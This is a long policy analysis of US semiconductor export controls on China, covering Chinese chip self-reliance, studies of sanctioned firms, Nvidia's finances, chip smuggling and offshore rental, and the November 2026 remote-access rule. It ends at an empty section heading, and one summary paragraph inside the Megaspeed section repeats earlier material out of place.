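China was trying to build a chip industry long before 2022. Its two largest contract chipmakers were founded in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. CSIS estimates that public spending since then has totalled about $150 billion, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the chips used in China by 2025, but they supplied only about 30%.

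The Chinese government found it easier to pay for chip factories than to persuade companies to buy from them. Officials had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with little success, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies a reason to switch, since Washington might cut off their foreign suppliers at any time. CSIS considers customers' new willingness to buy Chinese chips more important than the extra state money.

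Official pressure to replace foreign chips also grew. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors. Zhejiang Province aims to design and make chips at the 7 to 3 nm nodes within five years.

Beijing also discourages purchases that Washington permits. In August 2025, weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Washington later approved sales of the much stronger H200. According to CSIS, Beijing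 responded by encouraging companies to buy American chips only when "absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies now need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

Beijing's behaviour supports arguments on both sides of the American debate. It suggests that Beijing would protect Huawei whatever Washington did, which weakens the claim that the controls created Huawei's market. But Beijing did not block Nvidia when the company held 95% of the market, and began to do so only after Washington had shown it could cut off supplies. The controls may therefore have caused a change in Beijing's policy that lifting them would no longer reverse.

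### Chinese tools in Chinese factories

The clearest sign that Chinese buyers changed their behaviour after 2022 is in their purchases of chipmaking machines. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls, despite years of state support. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, their share is now 40%.

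Even if the Chinese share had risen from zero in 2014 to 15% in 2021, it would have grown by only about two percentage points a year. At that pace it would have reached about 24% in 2025, 11 points below the actual share. The controls may not account for the whole gap, because Chinese tools were improving and Chinese companies were building many factories for older chips, which need less advanced machines. But the sudden faster growth is hard to explain without the controls, because the state had been paying for Chinese tools all along and customers had not wanted them.

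Chinese chipmakers are also replacing American machines with those from other suppliers where they can. American toolmakers told CSIS that many of them were still selling more to China because the industry there was growing, but that their sales would have been much higher without these replacements.

These gains probably come from machines for older chips, and lithography remains the weak point. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing China's first immersion DUV machine. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines, and SMIC uses Dutch ones to make its 7 nm chips. If the Chinese version works reliably at high volume, SMIC can expand without depending on Dutch export licences.

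### Evidence from an older rule

Market shares alone cannot show what Chinese companies would have done without the controls, so economists compare companies affected by American restrictions with similar companies that were not. One useful case is a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS first proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data through 2013 to compare Chinese manufacturers that had imported goods in the 59 remaining categories with manufacturers that had imported only goods in the dropped ones.

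The affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by almost 90% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Their R&D spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Applications rose both in fields close to the restricted goods and in unrelated fields, and the effects grew over time.

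The R&D figure is less secure than the patent figure. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a close counterpart, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D did not. BIS also considered military value and whether other countries sold the products when it chose the 18 dropped categories, so the companies that imported them may have differed from others in other ways.

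Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, which stood to gain most from replacing American imports. Their patent applications in related fields rose by 361%, while those in other fields did not change significantly. Critics of the controls would expect this pattern, but the numbers are tiny, with the average supplier going from about 0.02 related applications a year to about 0.09. Tax records of who sold to whom were available only from 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same links existed years earlier, but some suppliers may have won those customers because of the rule.

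### Companies on the Entity List

Later studies compare companies sanctioned through the Entity List with similar firms that were not, but they measure different things. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper. Hayakawa and Yang examined R&D budgets. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied company finances in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, written for MITRE, an American research organisation. Two papers looked at both R&D and patents: Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft that its authors call very preliminary.

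| Study | Firms covered | Effect of being on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that Washington sanctioned in 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private firms, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |
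| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | R&D and patents up |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Sanctioned firms, their industry peers and their Chinese suppliers | R&D and patents up |

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure R&D. Several earlier studies divided it by a company's total assets, a ratio that can rise without any extra research if assets fall. Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned firms' assets fell by about 6% in the year the US government listed them, while their R&D did not change significantly.

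In the World Bank study, the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Other sanctioned firms did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. This suggests that losing American expertise did more harm than losing American goods. The 2007 rule mainly cut off goods, which may be why the companies it affected did more research. The 2022 controls restrict both goods and the help that American engineers may give to advanced Chinese factories.

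A sanctioned firm can also do badly while its suppliers benefit. Cao and colleagues found that patenting fell slightly among other Chinese firms in the same fields but rose modestly in the fields that supplied them. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that suppliers' share prices rose when Washington sanctioned their customers, apparently because investors expected these suppliers to replace American ones. None of these studies measures the net effect on the whole chip industry, which the critics' argument depends on.

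State support may explain why sanctioned firms did not cut their research. Hayakawa and Yang find that government subsidies to these firms rose by about 23%, with the largest increases going to firms under the strictest licensing policy. In the MITRE study, sanctioned firms lost more than half their revenue on average but did not become significantly less solvent. Most sanctioned firms therefore did not gain the sales that the critics' argument predicts, and Huawei's success with AI chips is not typical. The evidence better supports the next step in the critics' argument, that the state provides more money.

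Patents are also an imperfect guide to progress. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by up to 40% in restricted fields. The paper suggests that Chinese companies had less to gain from inventing for an American market that was closing to them. A company may also file fewer patents abroad because it no longer expects to sell there, or file more to please officials who hand out subsidies. Neither change shows whether a factory is making more working chips per wafer.

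### How far the 2007 case resembles AI chips

The companies affected by the 2007 rule managed fairly well without the restricted goods. Their imports of those goods collapsed, but their total sales fell only 3.4% relative to the comparison group. AI companies cannot do without AI chips as easily, so they have a stronger reason to find a replacement.

A replacement is also much harder to make. Since 2022 Washington has restricted AI chips, the memory inside them and many of the machines for making both, so a Chinese company that tries to replace one of these faces restrictions on the others. Cao and colleagues found that American sanctions did less damage in fields where Chinese technology was already close to American. The gap is smaller in older chips than in the most advanced ones, where SMIC has about half of TSMC's transistor density.

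Today's controls have therefore probably prompted more research than the 2007 rule did, but each yuan spent on advanced chips is likely to bring less progress. Even for the 2007 rule, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

### What China would have done anyway

Chinese technology was becoming more self-reliant before the controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific terms in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier papers using the same terms. Papers produced in China accounted for 1% of the matches in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States on this measure in 2021, a year before the chip controls. By 2025 it also led on this measure in semiconductors and AI, though not in high-performance computing.

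This evidence supports the view that much of China's progress would have happened anyway, but it concerns published science. Chipmaking also depends on practical knowledge that companies do not publish, such as how to keep a machine aligned to within a few nanometres. The 2021 date is earlier than the 2022 controls, but Washington had already restricted Huawei and SMIC by then. Chan traces the acceleration of China's chip programme to both those earlier measures and the later ones.

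Even without the controls, Beijing would probably have kept funding chip factories, and Chinese scientists would have kept improving. But Chinese customers would probably have bought far fewer Chinese AI chips and machines, because they had shown little interest in them before. The controls are therefore most likely to have sped up adoption and the improvements that come from having more users.

### Replacing Nvidia without catching up

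Huawei's rising share of the Chinese market is good evidence that domestic chips are replacing imports, but little evidence of how close China is to the frontier. A country that imported no AI chips would have a domestic share of 100%, however weak its own chips were. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped almost as many chips in China as Nvidia did, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output for the year to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's worldwide output.

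CSIS argues that the controls are producing real Chinese innovation. Its examples include an Alibaba AI chip said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, a prototype EUV machine and a laboratory chip that computes with light. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its chips, but the EUV machine and the light-based chip are still far from mass production. Chan also thinks the controls have stimulated Chinese chipmaking but does not expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future.

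So far, the controls have almost certainly made Huawei's chips worse than they would otherwise have been. Without the controls, Huawei could order logic dies from TSMC and buy the best South Korean memory, so its AI chips would be better but contain fewer Chinese parts. The controls would leave China with better chips in the end only if Chinese suppliers became at least as good as the foreign ones Huawei lost. SMIC's trials of a Chinese lithography machine are better evidence of whether that is happening than Huawei's market share is.

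## What the controls cost American chip companies

The controls could also erode the American lead by weakening American chip companies. These companies pay for their next products largely out of current sales, and the controls reduce their sales in China. If Huawei then grew strong enough at home to export, the American companies could lose customers in other countries too.

The lost revenue affects the American lead in AI only if it leads companies to do less research on AI chips or the machines that make them. Otherwise, lower profits would hurt shareholders without changing the technology.

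### Three studies of American firms

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), cited earlier for its findings on Chinese firms, is mainly about their American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues took the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions from three American restriction lists. They used a database of supply relationships to find the American companies that sold to them, and compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry.

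When Washington put a Chinese customer on its export control list, the American supplier's share price fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment then fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened lending to them. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in America or friendly countries.

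This is good evidence that listings hurt suppliers, but it covers every industry, and the data end soon after the October 2022 chip controls began. The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects what investors expect a company to earn and is not money taken from a research budget. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities had changed little.

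ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates what would happen if American companies lost the entire Chinese market for chips of every kind, a much more drastic scenario than the current rules. They sold about $77 billion of chips there in 2024, roughly a quarter of their worldwide sales. ITIF assumes they would keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion in the first year, from $56 billion. If they lost only a quarter of their Chinese sales, it would fall by about $3 billion.

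The estimate is of little use for judging losses on AI chips, because the $77 billion includes everything from phone memory to sensors. Logic chips of all kinds account for only $26 billion of it. The model also provides no evidence that lost sales reduce research, because that is one of its assumptions. ITIF considers this assumption cautious, since companies usually cut research by more than their revenue falls.

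ITIF estimates that Chinese companies would pick up $9 billion of the lost sales, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would pick up $62 billion. Many of these non-Chinese companies are in the supply chain for American AI chips, so some of the money would still pay for technology that Nvidia uses. Lost sales of AI processors, however, go mainly to Huawei and other Chinese designers, because American law also stops most foreign factories from making advanced AI processors for China.

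CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. It uses their earnings calls to identify which ones the controls affected, and compares their research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each round of controls.

| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | Up about 30% | Up about 30% |
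| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | Up 21% | Up 12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | Up 68% | Up 27% |

The lower row does not mean that the controls encouraged research. The companies affected by the 2022 controls sell to AI data centres and were growing quickly because of the AI boom. Without the controls, their research might have risen by more than 68%. CSIS offers the boom as one explanation for the rise and notes that patent data for the later period were not yet available. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it would miss any that had done badly enough to drop out. Given the study's figures, it is still hard to argue that research at the leading companies had shrunk by 2024.

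### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia had the most to lose in AI chips. Its accounts run to October 2026, and its financial years end in late January. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the table from Nvidia's annual filing that breaks down sales by where customers are headquartered.

| Financial year | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
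| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese sales doubled in the 2025 financial year, despite the controls in force since 2022, because it could still sell the weaker H20 chip without a licence. After BIS began to require a licence for the H20, Chinese sales fell by $5.4 billion the following year. Sales to customers with headquarters in the United States rose by $72 billion that same year, which more than made up for the loss. The suppliers in the New York Fed study, by contrast, could not replace their Chinese customers.

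The H20 decision caused a large immediate loss. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it had already made or ordered parts for, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). That was more than the $4.0 billion it spent on research in the same quarter. Its research spending still rose to $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $7.1 billion a year later, according to a company filing (Nvidia, 2026).

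Over that year Nvidia's revenue rose by 106% and its research spending by 64%, so research fell from 9.2% to 7.3% of revenue. Nvidia therefore does not set its research budget as a fixed share of sales. In the six months to July 2026 it spent $13.4 billion on research and paid $45.3 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It also raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt, so it has not had the trouble borrowing that the New York Fed study found among other suppliers.

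In the three months to October, Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. If none of that revenue came from China, and without the controls Chinese customers would have bought enough to make up 19% of the new total, as in the 2025 financial year, the controls cost Nvidia $27 billion in chip sales. If Nvidia had spent 7.3% of that on research, its research budget would have been $2 billion larger. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months, enough to pay for the extra research 14 times over without any sales in China.

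### When buyers want more chips than Nvidia can make

Even $27 billion is probably too high, because Nvidia would have had to make more chips, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide. While parts shortages limit its output, a chip sold to China is usually one that a customer elsewhere does not get, so Chinese orders would raise prices more than sales volume. The exception would be older or weaker chips made from parts that Nvidia could not use in its best products.

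Nvidia has come to rely little on China, and its growth does not depend on the chips it still appears to ship there. In August 2026, it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, and then exceeded that by almost $8 billion. It now expects $130 billion for the quarter ending in January, on the same assumption, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

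A lack of money is therefore very unlikely to be limiting Nvidia's chip development today. More cash would not make TSMC's next manufacturing process arrive sooner, and Nvidia can already outbid almost anyone for engineers and memory.

The case is less clear for American companies that make chipmaking machines, since Chinese factories have been replacing their products where they can. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers to restricted Chinese firms gained revenue, citing ASML as an example. American toolmakers may therefore be losing ground to Dutch and Japanese rivals. Such losses would hurt American industry, but they would reduce the American lead in AI only if they slowed improvements in the machines available to TSMC. TSMC remains a major customer of the American toolmakers, which gives them a reason to keep improving their machines.

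### If demand for AI chips fell

The argument about lost revenue would become stronger if demand for chips slumped. Nvidia would have chips to spare, so Chinese sales would add to its revenue instead of displacing other orders. Huawei would keep a home market that US and Chinese policies both protect, and could go on investing while Nvidia cut back.

Nvidia's sales could fall very far before it had to cut research. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October quarter. At that quarter's profit margins, revenue of about $12 billion would have covered them, so sales could have fallen by almost 90%. In practice prices would fall too, reducing margins, so the drop Nvidia could absorb would be smaller.

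Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers are a greater danger. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the production costs implied by Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, $390 billion equals more than two and a half years of purchases. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The H20 charge was a small example of what happens when Nvidia loses customers after ordering parts for them. A collapse in American demand could produce charges many times larger, and then a Chinese market worth tens of billions of dollars would matter a great deal.

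Washington could respond by permitting more sales to China, but Beijing already limits imports of Nvidia's chips and would have little reason to help a competitor of Huawei. ITIF notes that the American memory-chip maker Micron decided to stop supplying server chips to China after the Chinese government banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023. Some of the revenue that American companies have lost or could lose therefore depends on Chinese decisions that lifting the controls would not undo.

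### Selling Chinese chips to the rest of the world

Huang's first principle in his Senate statement was that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". The fear behind this is that Huawei will use its protected home market to develop a complete system of chips and software, then sell it abroad until developers everywhere write for Chinese hardware. Such a standard, like Nvidia's CUDA today, tends to strengthen itself because buyers prefer chips with plenty of software and programmers prefer chips with plenty of users.

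Huawei has expanded abroad before, becoming the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment in 2012 and of smartphones in 2020. But until 2020, TSMC could make its chips. Huawei's AI chips now depend on SMIC and on scarce memory, so it cannot expand abroad in the same way, even with good prices and sales staff.

For now, China has almost no AI chips to spare, which is why Huawei shelved its export plans in September 2026. If it exported a tenth of the output that Epoch AI expects for 2026, foreign customers would receive the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s. Nvidia ships that much computing power in about a day and a half. Exports would also leave Chinese AI companies with fewer chips, which would widen the American lead in compute in the short run.

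A tenth of Huawei's output would still be enough to supply one campus slightly larger than the company's own in Inner Mongolia, and a small country might build most of its AI infrastructure around such a campus. Beijing could accept having fewer chips at home for diplomatic reasons. A handful of such deals would give Huawei customers and experience abroad, but they would be far too small to move the world's developers away from CUDA.

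Huawei's CANN software could spread before its chips do if the company makes it open source as planned. But most foreign developers have little use for CANN without Huawei's chips. Leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips, so labs elsewhere are unlikely to adopt CANN soon.

The threat becomes more plausible around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as the most optimistic forecasts. Even then, Huawei would need to make more chips than Chinese buyers want, and their demand will presumably have grown too. Early signs of a serious export drive would be Huawei filling large foreign orders and foreign companies writing software for its chips without being paid to.

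The controls on China do not themselves stop Nvidia from selling to other countries. A rule like the rescinded framework of January 2025, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, would give foreign buyers a much more direct reason to look for other suppliers. Huang's argument about world markets is therefore stronger against restrictions on other countries than against restrictions on China.

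### Nvidia's stake in the argument

If the world builds its AI on American technology, much of the money will go to Nvidia. On the assumptions used above, unrestricted access to China could be worth $27 billion a quarter to Nvidia, or more than $100 billion a year, once it had enough chips to sell. Nvidia depends on the administration for its export licences and gave $25 million towards President Trump's ballroom, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026).

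At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years increasing Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang wrote in his statement that national security comes first and that Nvidia must comply with whatever policy the government sets.

His financial interest does not make his argument wrong, but Nvidia's own accounts undercut his claim about research money. They also suggest why the company would want the Chinese market even while it can sell everything it makes. China would be another large source of demand if American spending slowed, and keeping Chinese developers on CUDA would make it harder for Huawei to compete later.

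Huang's second principle, that America should be able to get more of the most advanced chips than any other country, is also compatible with very large sales to China. Nvidia would meet that condition if it sold half of its output to American buyers and 40% to Chinese ones, which would give American buyers only 25% more new Nvidia compute than Chinese buyers. Huang does not propose such a split in his statement, but he also does not specify how much larger the American share should be.

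## Other routes to American computing power: licensed sales, smuggling and offshore rental

Nvidia told investors to expect no sales of data-centre computing chips to China in late 2026, yet Chinese companies use hundreds of thousands of its chips. Export controls apply to particular transactions, and a chip can change hands or users many times after its first sale. A company in Malaysia may buy a chip lawfully and resell it to someone who ships it to China. Or the chip may stay in Malaysia while a Chinese lab uses it over the internet to train a model. Washington can also license a sale that its rules would otherwise prevent.

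These routes don't change the production gap, but they narrow the gap in installed compute, which is the one that matters to a Chinese lab planning its next model.

### Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

More than a million H20s went to China in 2024, when the chip needed no licence, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an interview with a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A million H20s can do only about as much arithmetic per second as 150,000 H100s. But in *The H20 Problem*, the Institute estimated that the H20 was about 20% better than the H100 at running finished models, and urged BIS to block it. Chinese companies had just ordered another 1.3 million H20s when BIS began to require a licence in April 2025.

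The Trump administration agreed that summer to let H20 sales resume. By December it had approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which argued against also allowing H200 sales. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and better memory, and no Chinese company can make a chip as powerful.

Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) describes the conditions. The exporter must show that the sale does not come at the expense of American buyers. The Chinese customer must adopt procedures for complying with the export restrictions and provide the chips for independent testing in the United States.

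The rule also caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the cap would allow sales of about 890,000 chips. Together, those chips would have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Actual deliveries have probably been far smaller. Nvidia assumes none in its forecasts, and Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval. The Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in early 2026 may include weaker cards that comply with the rules. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes such cards as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, along with rental abroad.

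The conditions are easiest to enforce before the chips leave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that they are difficult to audit once the chips are in China. IAPS concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips there, so the Chinese military will end up using some of them.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they use known cases to estimate how many went undetected. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) produced a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

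Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This allows for undetected smuggling. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. That is about a quarter of what China acquired through legal purchases and domestic production, which implies that those sources supplied roughly 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of the compute in China at the median, 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top.

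In *No Red Flags*, a newer report for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate, writing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for a million H100s if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan reports with China.

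That discrepancy proves only that goods took an indirect route, as ordinary servers may also do. Prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips.

Fortune has reported on a single smuggling scandal involving $2.5 billion, which also drew attention to former staff of the American server maker Super Micro. On the same assumptions, that is worth about 50,000 chips.

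Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify how restricted chips enter China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s on a network linked to the state-owned China Telecom. Such finds confirm that the newest chips reach China but give little indication of how many.

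### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips and supplied computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

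Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce then paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held up a proposed Entity Listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury secretary. Meanwhile, the Justice Department asked Commerce for the case and opened a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. That investigation was still ongoing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

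Chinese companies can get American computing power through licensed sales, smuggling and offshore rental. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 export rules, but since April 2025 the US government has required a license to sell it to China. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, because the controls mainly restrict exports of hardware rather than remote access to it.

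On 23 November BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Four days later, The Business Times reported that restricted chips were at a data centre in China, including a rack of one of Nvidia's most powerful systems (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

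BIS therefore took about two years to act on its suspicions, and did so only after the affair became public. A listing also applies only to future purchases and does not recover chips a company already has.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that could not buy H100s could lawfully rent thousands of them in another country, where the hardware stayed while the lab received the results. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls.

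In October 2026 newspapers reported that remote access was giving China the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and would give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews, relaying a South China Morning Post report, attributes those figures to the Institute for Progress.

| Compute available to Chinese firms, million H100e | October 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
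| All other sources | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

Rental would therefore supply more than two-fifths of the growth. The Institute for Progress also expected American-designed chips to make up about 65% of the 2027 total, or roughly 5.7 million H100e, which leaves about 3.1 million for Chinese chips.

The estimate for 2026 is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound is an extreme case in which Chinese companies rent everything that American labs do not. The lower bound is based on reported deals, and the author considers it more likely. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million. That is fairly close to the lower bound, but the two figures could share the same errors if both draw on the same press reports.

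Estimates of China's total compute vary as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress's October figure of 4.6 million is near the top of that range, though by then Chinese companies had had six more months to add chips.

A few very large deals may account for much of the rental. The American cloud company Oracle shares a Southeast Asian cluster with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. SemiAnalysis expected the cluster to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in mid-2026. That would be more than 550,000 H100e, over half the Institute for Progress's total.

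BIS began to map these rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia then acted before the government did. By early November, Downing reported, it was requiring its cloud partners to reserve 51% of a data centre for non-Chinese customers, which still leaves almost half for Chinese customers.

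### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the general freedom to rent American computing power with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while it was still open to public comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

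BIS still does not treat renting as an export, but it restricts the supply of chips to the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

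Compute counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 because of its fast 4-bit mode, so about 220, or three racks, reach it. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier training run. The cluster that SemiAnalysis described would be about a thousand times the limit.

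Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system.
- The rule covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before turning them over to a Chinese one.
- Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

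BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to import the chips, while an American one building in Malaysia does not, though both still face the limit on Chinese customers.

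The rule also affects Chinese chip designers that use foreign factories. If BIS has not approved a designer, factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic die is restricted, and the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent is based. This should make it harder to buy from TSMC through shell companies, as Huawei did. But Chinese designers who lose access to foreign factories will turn to SMIC, giving it more of the guaranteed demand that critics of the controls worry about.

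Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks froze loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. These reports are strong evidence that the rule changed expectations, but it is too early to measure how much compute Chinese labs have lost.

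### Enforcement problems and pending bills

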